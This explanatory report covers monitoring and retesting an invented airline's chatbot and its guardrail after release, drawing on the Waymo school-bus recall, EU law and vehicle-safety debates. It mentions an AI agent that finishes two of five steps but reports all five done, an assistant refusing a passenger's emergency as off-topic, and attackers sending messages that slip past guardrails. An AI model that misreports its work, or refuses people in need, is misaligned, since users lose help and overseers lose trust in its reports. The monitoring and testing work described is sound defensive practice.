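The invented airline's assistant now handles all one million conversations a month, and its guardrail flags 10,890 of them. Staff can't tell from that number how many violations still reach passengers. The evidence that supported the release will also become outdated as fares, passengers, attackers and the rented model change. The airline therefore has to keep estimating its error rates from live traffic and repeat some of its tests whenever it changes part of the application.

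### What to record and who may read it

Staff have five sources of information, and each has a gap:

| Source | What it shows | What it leaves out | Privacy limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged conversations | Caught violations and wrongful blocks | Everything the guardrail let through | Mask names, card numbers and booking numbers for anyone not handling the case |
| Random sample of unflagged conversations | Missed violations | Rare failures, unless the sample is huge | Read no more than the estimate needs, since these passengers did nothing to prompt a review |
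| Appeals against a block | Wrongful blocks that passengers care about | Passengers who give up | Open only the conversation in dispute |
| Passenger reports | Errors that cost someone money | Errors that passengers still believe | Store contact details separately |
| Incidents | One serious failure in full detail | How common it is | Remove dates and routes before sharing the account |

The airline also has to record which version of the model, instructions, guardrail and fare page each conversation used. Otherwise nobody can work out later which of them caused a mistake.

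Reports give only a minimum count of incidents. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated a Waymo car that had passed a stopped school bus. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA (2025) judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. Similarly, if one in 20 misled passengers complains, five complaints imply about 100 misled passengers. The airline can learn what share of its own misled passengers complain only by comparing complaints with a random sample.

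Removing names from incident reports doesn't always protect users' identities. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, cites research showing that the times and activities in an incident report can help a third party identify a user. For instance, a report that mentions flying from Boise to Lisbon for a funeral on a given Tuesday could identify the passenger, because few people would make that trip.

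Deleting records early protects passengers' privacy but can also remove evidence they need. If the airline deletes conversations after 30 days, it will have no record of having given a passenger a false 90-day deadline when that passenger applies in the third month. Keeping conversations for 120 days would cover that case, if data protection law allows it.

### Estimating violations from the flag rate

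The guardrail's flags include both caught violations and wrongful blocks:

flag rate = prevalence × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − prevalence) × false-block rate

Solving for prevalence, the share of all conversations that contain a violation, gives

prevalence = (flag rate − false-block rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false-block rate)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The airline's flag rate is 1.089%, so with a 10% miss rate and a 1% false-block rate, the prevalence is 0.089% ÷ 0.89 = 0.1%. This is the right answer, but it depends on knowing the false-block rate almost exactly:

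| False-block rate | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.21% |
| 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1.1% | −0.01% |

A negative prevalence is impossible, so at least one of the rates in the last row must be wrong. The airline can't rule that row out with the tests it has. If the guardrail wrongly flagged 200 of the 20,000 chats in shadow mode, the actual false-block rate could be between about 0.86% and 1.14%. The estimated prevalence would then range from below zero to 0.26%. Staff would have to label about 1.2 million acceptable conversations to know the prevalence to within a fifth of its value, and by then they could count the violations directly.

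The formula works much better when violations are common. If 5% of conversations contained one, the same error in the false-block rate would change the estimate only from 5% to 4.9%.

### Sampling flagged and unflagged conversations separately

Reading the conversations in two groups avoids the problem. Employees already take over every blocked conversation, so they can mark each one as a violation or a wrongful block. They count 900 violations among the 10,890 blocked conversations, so nobody has to assume a false-block rate.

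That leaves 989,110 unflagged conversations. Staff read a random sample of 5,000, which takes about 167 hours at two minutes each. If they find no violations, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the violation rate of 3 in 5,000, or 0.06%. At that rate, the unflagged conversations would still include about 590 missed violations a month.

A clean sample is therefore weak evidence. If the guardrail misses 100 violations a month, a sample of 5,000 conversations will contain none of them 60% of the time. Even if it missed 500, half of all violations, the sample would be clean 8% of the time. Combining a year of clean samples would lower the upper bound on misses to about 50 a month, but only if the application and its users stayed much the same all year.

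A judge can help staff find more of the misses. Suppose it misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable conversations, and its errors are unrelated to the guardrail's. Staff then sample three groups:

| Group | Conversations a month | Number staff read | Violations they would probably find | Estimate for the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail flagged it | 10,890 | All | 900 | 900 |
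| Only the judge flagged it | 9,980 | 2,000 | 18 | 90 |
| Neither flagged it | 979,130 | 5,000 | None | Up to about 590 |

Staff read about a fifth of the middle group, so each violation they find there represents about five. With another 67 hours of work, they get 18 missed violations to study instead of at most one. The upper bound on violations in the last group hardly changes. If the judge misses the same kinds of violations as the guardrail, that group could still contain hundreds, and only the random sample can put an upper bound on the number.

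These calculations assume that staff notice every violation they read. Staff who read thousands of harmless conversations will lose concentration, so the airline should mix some known violations into the conversations they review. If they catch 80 of 100 planted violations, they probably miss about a fifth of the real ones too, and the bound rises from 590 to about 740.

### Telling a change in traffic from a change in the guardrail

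Error rates can drift when incoming messages, the airline's rules or the model change. A storm may strand thousands of passengers, or the airline may open a route that brings in more messages in Portuguese. An attacker may post a message that gets past the guardrails, and dozens of near-copies may arrive the same evening. If the airline shortens a deadline, last month's correct answer becomes a violation. The supplier may also update the rented model, which can change how the assistant phrases its replies.

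The flag rate is a poor indicator of these changes because wrongful blocks make up 92% of the flags. If the guardrail began to miss half of all violations instead of a tenth, the flag rate would fall from 1.089% to 1.049%. This drop of less than 4% is about as much as the rate can vary by chance in a week.

The flag rate can also jump when the guardrail hasn't changed. Suppose refund requests make up 20% of conversations, and the guardrail flags 3% of them and 0.61% of all other conversations. If a storm raises the share of refund requests to 40%, the overall flag rate goes from 1.09% to 1.57%, although the rate within each group stays the same. Staff should therefore check the flag rate for each type of request before they suspect the guardrail.

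To find the cause of a change, the airline can run two saved test sets every week. One contains 1,000 recorded drafts, which go straight to the guardrail. The other contains 1,000 recorded questions, which go through the whole application so that the model writes new answers.

| Verdicts on saved drafts | Flags on new answers to saved questions | Likely cause of a change in the live flag rate |
|---|---|---|
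| Same | Same | Passengers or attackers are writing differently |
| Same | Different | The model, its instructions or its documents changed |
| Different | Usually different | The guardrail changed, or a model it relies on did |

The first set can reveal small changes because its inputs are identical each week. If the guardrail is a classifier that always gives the same score to the same text, even one different verdict means that something has changed. A judge's verdicts can vary on the same text, so staff first have to run the judge several times to learn how much variation is normal.

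Neither set reveals a change in policy. If the fare rule has changed since last week, the guardrail can give the same verdicts as it did then and be wrong. Recording which rule each saved case's label depends on helps staff find and relabel the affected cases.

Many companies would struggle to do all this. Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops, where participants asked basic questions such as how to detect when a model has become stale. Participants also complained that they lacked reliable labelled data to compare with live results. The saved sets reduce this second problem because staff have to label them only once per policy.

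### What to rerun after a change

Running every test after every edit would be slow, so the airline decides in advance which ones each kind of change requires:

| Change | What to rerun | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Replay, simulated conversations, automated attacks, and the guardrail on the new model's own mistakes | A new model makes different mistakes |
| New instructions | A smaller replay, off-topic questions, near-miss pairs | A sentence about refunds can affect answers about baggage |
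| New or changed tool | Every condition of the refund and booking limits, with slow and failed responses | Faults can arise between parts that each work |
| New policy | Near-miss pairs for the new rule, after relabelling the affected cases | Some old labels are now wrong |
| New guardrail or threshold | Recorded drafts, saved attacks, harmless messages that resemble attacks | Reducing one error can increase the other |

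A new model requires the most work because the guardrail's miss rate depends on which mistakes it has to catch. Suppose a better model breaks the policy in 500 conversations a month, half as many as before, but its mistakes are subtler and the guardrail misses 30% of them. Then 150 violations get through each month instead of 100, which costs the airline another $40,000 a month.

The software company Datadog has automated this kind of retesting for AI Guard, which checks its agents' prompts, outputs and tool calls. Mola, Guo and Potts explain in *Evaluating our AI Guard application to improve quality and control cost* that developers record every change to a rule, classifier or prompt as a new version. Software tests that version on labelled examples from simulated attacks and anonymised real traffic, then attaches a comparison with the old version to the proposed code change. In one case,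 the guardrail had flagged a request for help with maths because it mistook Python code in the answer for an attack. Developers adjusted the classifier and confirmed that it still caught as many real attacks. The article promotes Datadog's monitoring product and gives no error rates, so it is more useful as an example of the procedure than as evidence of its benefits.

In September 2026, Red Hat published a similar comparison of two guardrails against prompt injection, both tested on the same labelled prompts. A set of text patterns missed 83% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 3% of the acceptable prompts. A small trained classifier missed 18% and wrongly blocked 2%. The classifier was slower, with a median delay of 45 milliseconds compared with 14 for the patterns, and one in 20 of its checks took 294 milliseconds or more.

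A slow guardrail can miss violations. If an application waits 200 milliseconds for its guardrail and then continues without it, this classifier would leave at least 5% of messages unchecked. A regression test should therefore measure speed under the live application's time limit.

### Repeated runs and test sets that wear out

Suppose the airline has 200 regression tests and, because the model's answers vary, the assistant passes each one 98% of the time. On average, four tests fail per run, and the chance that all 200 pass is under 2%. A rule that every test must pass would block almost every release, including harmless ones. Developers would soon start rerunning failed tests until they passed. This would hide real faults, since a test that fails 30% of the time has a 70% chance of passing on the second attempt.

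A better rule is to run each test 20 times and investigate any that fails at least three times. A test whose failure rate is still 2% will fail that often less than 1% of the time, so 200 such tests will produce one or two false alarms on average. If a test's failure rate has risen to 20%, the rule will detect it 79% of the time. Developers can then rerun the suspicious tests with more repetitions. The limit on total refunds needs a stricter rule, because it is ordinary code and should never fail.

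Tuning a guardrail on a test set also makes that set unreliable for measuring the guardrail's performance, as happened with the 1,200 conversations from the airline's first trial. If developers write a rule for each of the 20 violations that the guardrail missed in the second trial, its miss rate on that trial's conversations falls to zero, but it may still miss nearly 10% of new violations. Datadog sensibly adds unusual cases from live use to its test data, but this doesn't solve the problem.

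The airline should keep two test sets. The regression set contains every fault developers have fixed, and the guardrail should pass nearly all of it. The measurement set consists of recent conversations that developers have never seen, and staff replace it once its results have influenced a change. Monitoring supplies the new cases, but staff have to include missed violations in the right proportion. A set made only from conversations the guardrail flagged would contain no misses, so the current guardrail would score perfectly on it.

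### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo's problems with school buses show that a change in one part of a system can cause a failure in another, and that it is hard to confirm a repair. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released software that predicted other road users' intentions differently. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions sometimes made the software treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus. The car then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

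Waymo had installed the release widely by mid-September. Its monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, three days before the first related police citation. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and a safety committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October. Waymo tested the fix and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. It reported 12 citations and no collisions.

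The violations continued. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed the updated cars did better than human drivers around school buses, but the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted five more incidents in November. By mid-January the district had counted 24 in total, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

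One of the later cases had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. A software fix for the original fault would not have prevented this mistake.

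In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This is worrying, but it doesn't prove the fix failed, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the inquiry. For example, if there were 15 incidents in the first two months and 20 in the next twelve, most would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen by more than three-quarters.

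A fair comparison would use the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus. Outsiders can't calculate that rate because the total number of incidents isn't public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo told the site's sources that it had received no citations since March 2026.

The airline should likewise test a fix in the situations that used to cause the fault. If the assistant gave a wrong deadline in 5% of answers about bereavement fares before the fix, about 600 correct answers in a row to such questions afterward would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is now below 0.5%. The assistant's overall violation rate would be a poor guide, because it could fall just because fewer bereaved passengers wrote that month.

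While developers work on a repair, the airline can also narrow the operating domain. Waymo did this in 2026 after finding that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. It tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while it developed a permanent remedy (NHTSA, 2026). The airline could send every bereavement question to staff until the repair has passed its tests.

Updating a chatbot is much easier than recalling older cars with mechanical faults, but an update changes only future answers. Passengers who already received a false deadline will still believe it. The airline's closest equivalent to a recall is to search its saved conversations for the same mistake and write to everyone who received it.

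Self-driving car companies must also report certain crashes to NHTSA. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school on 23 January 2026, Waymo told the regulator the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). An airline that runs a fare chatbot usually has no such duty, so other airlines may never hear about a fault that their own chatbots share.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

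Medical regulators face a similar problem with software that improves after approval. They need to limit updates so that the original approval still means something, without delaying useful improvements by requiring a new application for each one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can therefore approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and the criteria for passing, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

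For example, a company whose program reads chest scans might get permission to retrain it on images from more hospitals, provided that the new version detects at least as many tumours as the old one on a separate test set. Using the program to diagnose a different disease would fall outside that plan.

The airline's managers can make the same kind of agreement with their developers:

- Developers may add borderline examples to the policy or move the guardrail's threshold between 0.45 and 0.55 if both error rates stay within their limits on new conversations.
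- A new model from the same supplier also needs a replay, automated attacks and a canary release.
- A new tool, a new language or a higher refund limit goes back to the managers, who review the whole safety case.

A written plan prevents arguments about whether a change is "small", but a small change can still have large effects. Waymo's prediction update, for example, was part of an ordinary release. The airline should therefore stop a change if monitoring shows an unexpected rise in errors, even if managers approved the change in advance.

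### European law and NIST's report

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release under a written plan. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, changed the timetable. Under the signed text from the Council of the European Union (2026), the main requirements for high-risk systems apply from these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as software that selects job applicants
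- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products, such as medical devices

The European Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plan, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

The start date of the monitoring duty itself is less clear. The amendment delayed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not the separate articles on monitoring and serious incidents. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists those articles as applying to AI in certain regulated products since 2 August 2026. They seem unlikely to have much effect before the rules that define high-risk systems apply, so companies making these products should get legal advice instead of relying on either date.

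Providers must also report serious incidents, such as those that cause death or serious harm to health. They normally report to national authorities. A company that makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it usually reports to the EU's AI Office instead, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Most systems already in use before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption spares companies from redoing old paperwork, but it also gives them a reason to put off major improvements. The invented airline's assistant probably isn't high-risk, because the law doesn't list answering fare questions as a high-risk use. If the assistant gave a wrong deadline, that would rarely count as a serious incident.

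The United States offers less guidance on monitoring methods. Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six areas: whether the system works as intended, whether the service stays available, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance, and wider effects on society. Their report describes problems in each area but doesn't set a standard or recommend sample sizes. It draws on comments from workshop participants, so it is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but not of which monitoring methods work.

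One of their complaints was that nobody knew what to do once monitoring had found something unusual. The airline can write down the steps in advance. The employee on duty sends questions of the affected type to staff and saves the evidence. Developers look for the cause, while other staff search for passengers who received the same wrong answer. They write first to those who haven't travelled yet, because those passengers can still request the fare in time.

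## How far vehicle validation carries over to language applications

The invented airline took its operating domain, scenarios, staged release and safety case largely from vehicle engineering. Vehicle experts disagree about how much of vehicle validation applies to language applications, and the vehicles' own record is also disputed.

### Unlimited inputs

When Guardrails AI launched Snowglobe, Shreya Rajpal argued for simulation on the grounds that AI agents, like cars, face infinite possible inputs. This is true, but a spreadsheet also accepts endless combinations of numbers, and nobody simulates its users. Testing a sample of inputs works when passing a test is evidence about similar inputs, and when developers know roughly how common each kind of input is. Cars meet both conditions better than chatbots do. One extra word can make a correct fare rule false, and nobody knows how likely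 a passenger is to write a given message. Rajpal's argument therefore explains why developers need simulation, but doesn't show that it will work as well for text as for cars. She seems to accept this, since according to AI Engineer she thinks developers should trust simulated results only after checking them against human judgement and real outcomes.

Mykel Kochenderfer researches the safety of aircraft and automated vehicles at Stanford, and his group now also focuses heavily on validating language models. In Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety* (2025), he explains that engineers testing a collision avoidance system or a language model often run a huge number of simulations before they find one failure. They need many failures to work out what kinds there are and how likely each is. His group uses AI to guide the search for failures, which is harder for chat because near misses are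 hard to measure.

Kochenderfer also says that simulation can contribute to a safety case but can't make one alone, since nobody can guarantee that the simulator left nothing out. He recommends following simulation with a limited release, as Waymo did in San Francisco, and using the results to correct the simulator. For example, if the airline's canary release shows that real passengers mention their travel dates late, the simulated passengers should do the same.

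### A disputed record on the road

Rajpal and Kochenderfer both cite Waymo as an example. *AI vs. Human Drivers* (Schneier, 2025) describes two opposing views of driverless cars. A neurosurgeon wrote in the New York Times that they are a "public health breakthrough", and compared holding them back to giving patients a placebo after a trial has shown that the drug works. A co-author of *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book* also used drug trials as a comparison, but argued that a trial with so many deaths and injuries would have been halted.

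A count of deaths can't settle this, because a drug trial compares patients who take the drug with patients who don't. The neurosurgeon also needs a fair comparison, but robotaxi companies choose where and when their cars drive, while the figures for human drivers include drunk drivers and icy country roads.

The count also depends on which cars it includes. In her 2023 IEEE Spectrum article *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former safety adviser to the US road safety regulator, wrote that automotive AI had been linked to at least 25 deaths in the United States since 2016. Her figure includes driver-assistance systems, which a person is supposed to supervise, so it is a poor measure of robotaxi safety. She also wrote that self-driving cars seemed to have about twice the rate of rear-end collisions of human-driven ones. Waymo has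 driven many more miles since then, but regulators are still investigating how its cars behave around school buses.

Waymo used safety drivers and small releases as well as simulation, so even if its cars turn out to be much safer than human drivers, nobody can tell how much of that came from simulation. When Stanford HAI described the survey by Corso and colleagues in 2022, it reported no more than optimism that simulation might one day provide enough confidence.

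### Why Koopman rejects brute-force testing

Philip Koopman thinks many developers misunderstand what testing can do. In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (2025), he calls arguing safety by brute-force testing a "pervasive narrative". In June 2026 he complained of "a big misunderstanding that testing gets you safety" (quoted in James, 2026, *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety*).

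Koopman would start with a list of hazards, then test whether design changes have reduced them. Without the list, a program can do exactly what its specification requires and still hurt people. In *Just Turn Off All the Computers*, an episode of the Embedded podcast, he recalls rental scooters that braked suddenly and threw their riders. He guesses that the software might have braked because it registered the ride as unpaid, without checking whether the scooter was moving. The company would not have seen this in any number of test rides if the payments went through.

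On another podcast, the Center for Auto Safety's *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*, Koopman questions how a developer could know that a simulator had covered everything possible. A learned system may have trouble with things that people would not think to simulate.

*Certified Control* (2021), a paper on vehicle safety, adds that statistical testing doesn't use information about how a product is built. This keeps the test independent of the designers, but it means that testers don't concentrate on the weakest points. When the airline wrote out its safety case, it found that its weakest point was the guardrail's performance on the model's real mistakes.

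Koopman's approach works best when engineers can do something definite about a hazard once they have found it, such as limiting total refunds. The airline also knows that its application could write a misleading sentence about fares, but it has to rely on a classifier to catch one, and only tests can show how good the classifier is. The case for this guardrail therefore has to depend more on testing than Koopman would accept for a car, which is tolerable because the harm is much milder.

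### When a low average hides a problem

Robotaxi companies often argue that their cars are safer than the average human driver. Koopman (2024) calls this only a starting point and argues that companies should also avoid, for example, negligent driving and shifting risk onto vulnerable people. Car standards commonly define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, which Koopman considers insufficient, just as food can be non-toxic without being edible.

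In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and the law professor William Widen imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. Many people would reject it despite the lower total. As a real example, they cite 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department, 11 of them around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. The district has an unusually large number of emergencies, which probably explains part of the concentration. Koopman and Widen would define safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which low total risk is only one.

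The airline could run into the same problem with a new guardrail:

| Passengers | Conversations a month | Violations missed now | Violations missed by the new guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing in Spanish | 40,000 | 4 | 20 |
| All others | 960,000 | 96 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 100 | 50 |

The new guardrail halves the cost of missed violations to $40,000, so it would pass under the airline's method of pricing errors. But passengers who write in Spanish would get five times as many false answers as before. A rule that no language group may have more than 1 missed violation in 5,000 conversations would block the change, because the Spanish rate would be 1 in 2,000. The rule would also push the developers towards the better option of using the new guardrail for everyone except Spanish speakers, which leaves 34 missed violations a month.

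### Cummings's warnings

Cummings argues that self-driving cars and language models both make statistical guesses, so both fail in ways that are hard to predict. One of her examples is phantom braking, when a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. By May 2022 the US regulator had received 758 complaints about it in two Tesla models. She notes that changing the word order of a prompt can similarly change a language model's reply.

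She also stresses that AI systems need upkeep. In March 2023 a Cruise robotaxi hit the back of an articulated bus. According to Cruise, the software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected the laser measurements that showed the real position. A language application can make a similar mistake if the model answers from an old fare rule in its training data instead of the page it has just retrieved. The airline can test for this by changing a deadline, as it does to test whether its guardrail follows the policy.

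Some of her argument is out of date. She wrote in 2023 that language models couldn't handle missing information, or learn about anything new until it was common enough to enter their training data. Models now reason far better, and applications look up current documents. Her point about upkeep still holds, but much of that upkeep is now done on the documents rather than the model.

Cummings is blunter in later slides, *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, writing that generative AI should "never" be used in safety-critical systems. A passenger can send the airline's fare assistant a safety-critical message at any time, even though the airline might think it complies because the assistant isn't a safety-critical system.

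### What physics rules out

Physical limits on movement let engineers calculate how soon anything near a car could reach its path, but no such limit applies to a passenger's next message to an assistant. A pedestrian 20 metres from the road who runs at 5 metres a second needs four seconds to reach it, and a car travelling at 35 miles an hour on a dry road can stop in under three. The car therefore has time to react whatever the pedestrian does. In a conversation, the seventh message may describe a heart attack or contain an adversarial prompt even if the first six were about baggage.

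Developers therefore can't get the same worst-case guarantees for free text as for vehicles, and they should trust simulated coverage of it less. The strongest objection is that roads are less orderly than this suggests. Physics limits how fast objects on a road can move but not which objects appear there, and robotaxis have driven into wet concrete and dragged emergency tape down the street. Developers can also restrict text much more tightly than anyone can restrict a road. If the airline replaced free text with three buttons for refund requests, it could test every path through them.

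### Recognising harm

Kochenderfer describes aircraft safety as avoiding "metal hitting metal". Chatbot safety requires a very different kind of judgement, because a chatbot should explain why striking flint makes a spark but not how to make a bomb. Failures are also harder to detect in chat, since a false deadline looks like any other sentence, whereas a simulator can register every collision automatically. Counts of failures are therefore weaker evidence for chat, and the airline has to spend more of its budget on labelling.

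The difference between vehicles and language applications in how easily failures are detected is smaller than it first seems. A robotaxi can cause harm without hitting anything, such as by blocking a fire engine, and the company may learn of it only if somebody complains. An overpaid refund, by contrast, appears clearly in the airline's accounts. Failures are easy to recognise when there is a reliable record to check them against, which is another reason for the airline to have ordinary code copy deadlines from the fare table.

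### When stopping does harm

When a robotaxi can't work out what to do, it usually stops, much as a chatbot refuses to answer. Stopping or refusing can make things worse. Cummings describes 20 Cruise cars that lost their connection to the company's operations centre and caused a traffic jam. On another occasion, a concert overloaded the mobile network and stranded robotaxis. None of the San Francisco fire department's incidents with robotaxis is known to have injured anyone, but crews lost time they needed for emergencies.

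Suppose a passenger writes that her father has collapsed at the gate, and the assistant replies that it can only discuss fares. The request is outside the operating domain, so a test could count the refusal as correct, and neither the miss rate nor the false-block rate would reveal the harm. The airline needs separate tests that simulate emergencies, including some in languages the assistant doesn't support. These tests should check whether the assistant tells the passenger to call for help and how quickly an employee joins the conversation.

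In a single conversation, a chatbot can usually stop more safely than a car, because a refusal doesn't block the road and an employee can take over. But if the supplier's model goes down, the airline has about 1,400 conversations an hour to hand over. At six minutes each, they would keep 140 employees busy, compared with one or two for the guardrail's usual blocks. Vehicle companies learned from their stranded cars to plan for many failures at once, and the airline should do the same.

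### Rented models, cheap copies and shared flaws

A robotaxi company usually writes its own driving software and decides when to change it, but the airline rents its model and can't see inside it. The airline's safety case therefore has to rest mainly on the parts it controls, such as the refund limit, and on tests that it repeats often. The airline could do as carmakers do with their suppliers and ask for a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of changes. It could also run a downloadable model itself. In either case, it still wouldn't know why the model gives a particular answer, and Bloomfield and Rushby want that kind of understanding before they trust a system beyond its tests.

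A chat application is easier to test than a car because it can be copied. The airline can start a thousand copies of its assistant at the same point in a conversation and compare their answers, whereas a vehicle company can't put a thousand identical cars at the same wet junction. This is a reason to test the real application much more heavily than vehicle companies can test real cars. However, somebody still has to check the answers, and the copies don't reproduce the passengers who use the assistant.

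The copies also share every flaw. Robotaxis do too, but someone who wants to exploit a flaw in a car generally has to find such a car on the road, while a chatbot can be attacked from anywhere. This supports treating security as the closer model for attacks, and *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) also looks to cybersecurity for lessons. However, a repair reaches every copy at once, and the airline can switch off its refund tool in seconds, though only after somebody notices the attack. Stolen refunds should show up in the accounts within a day, whereas a false fare promise may not be discovered until the passenger makes a claim.

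### Managing a fallible employee

Companies had to make critical systems safe long before AI, even though the people running them made mistakes. Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, propose learning from how they did it. After an error, a company can blame and retrain the person, or change the system around them so that errors are less likely or do less damage. Bellay and colleagues think that AI developers rely too much on retraining the model and should pay more attention to its connections with the rest of the system.

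The paper takes a list of twelve common causes of human error and looks for an equivalent of each in AI agents. The equivalent of fatigue is having more information than the model can process, which may make it lose track of a safety instruction. The equivalent of pressure is putting speed ahead of accuracy, which the paper compares to an agent that completes two steps of a five-step task and reports all five as done. Some of the matches are strained, and the paper includes no experiments. Still, many of the remedies are practical, such as splitting up long tasks and designing tools that reject unreasonable requests.

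The airline already manages its clerks this way. A new clerk can't approve a large refund alone, and supervisors check a sample of calls. These controls suit the assistant too, and they work without a list of everything passengers might say. But they rely on employees making different mistakes. If one of 200 clerks misunderstands the bereavement rule, she misleads a small share of the passengers who ask about it, and a colleague may correct her. If the assistant misunderstands it, every passenger who asks could get the same wrong answer. The airline should therefore test the assistant on each rule far more thoroughly than it would test a clerk.

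### Controlling whole conversations

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, borrow from robotics a way to control a system while it runs. They describe a conversation as a series of states:

next state = f(s, a, ξ)

Here s is the current state, a is the system's next action, and ξ is everything the system can't control, including what the user does. An action is admissible only if the next state is safe for every possible ξ. A system that starts in a safe state and takes only admissible actions will stay safe, as long as an admissible action is always available.

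Vehicle validation carries over well to the airline's refund limit. The state is the total refund requested on a booking, and it is safe if the total is at most $200 or a larger amount has been approved. After a request for $150, the assistant can request up to $50 more without approval. The software has to count requests instead of confirmed payments, or a slow payment system would let the double refund through. Vehicle validation doesn't carry over to misleading statements, because a passenger might misunderstand almost any reply, and no software can reliably tell whether she has.

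For such cases, Ramnauth and colleagues use an approximation, an output check called an "observer" that also considers the earlier conversation. One of its rules might require a reply to a frustrated user to score at least 0.50 for empathy, with a tolerance of 0.05. The observer would accept a reply that scores 0.47 and send back one that scores 0.21. Software has to estimate both the frustration and the empathy, so the observer will make mistakes and needs validation like any other guardrail.

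The group has used this design in robots that make small talk, train autistic adults in conversation at home, and calm distressed children at a school. Models told to make small talk drifted into giving information and advice, though each reply could seem acceptable on its own. In the home study, the most important safe behaviour was often to do nothing, for example when the robot detected that people were already talking. Ramnauth and colleagues acknowledge that the design offers no absolute guarantee and that these studies don't show it works better than the alternatives.

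Their work does give the airline a good reason to test for gradual drift. A simulated passenger could ask about the same 90-day deadline ten times, a little more insistently each time. If the assistant starts with "I can't confirm that" and ends by explaining how to claim within 90 days, a test of only its first reply would miss the violation.
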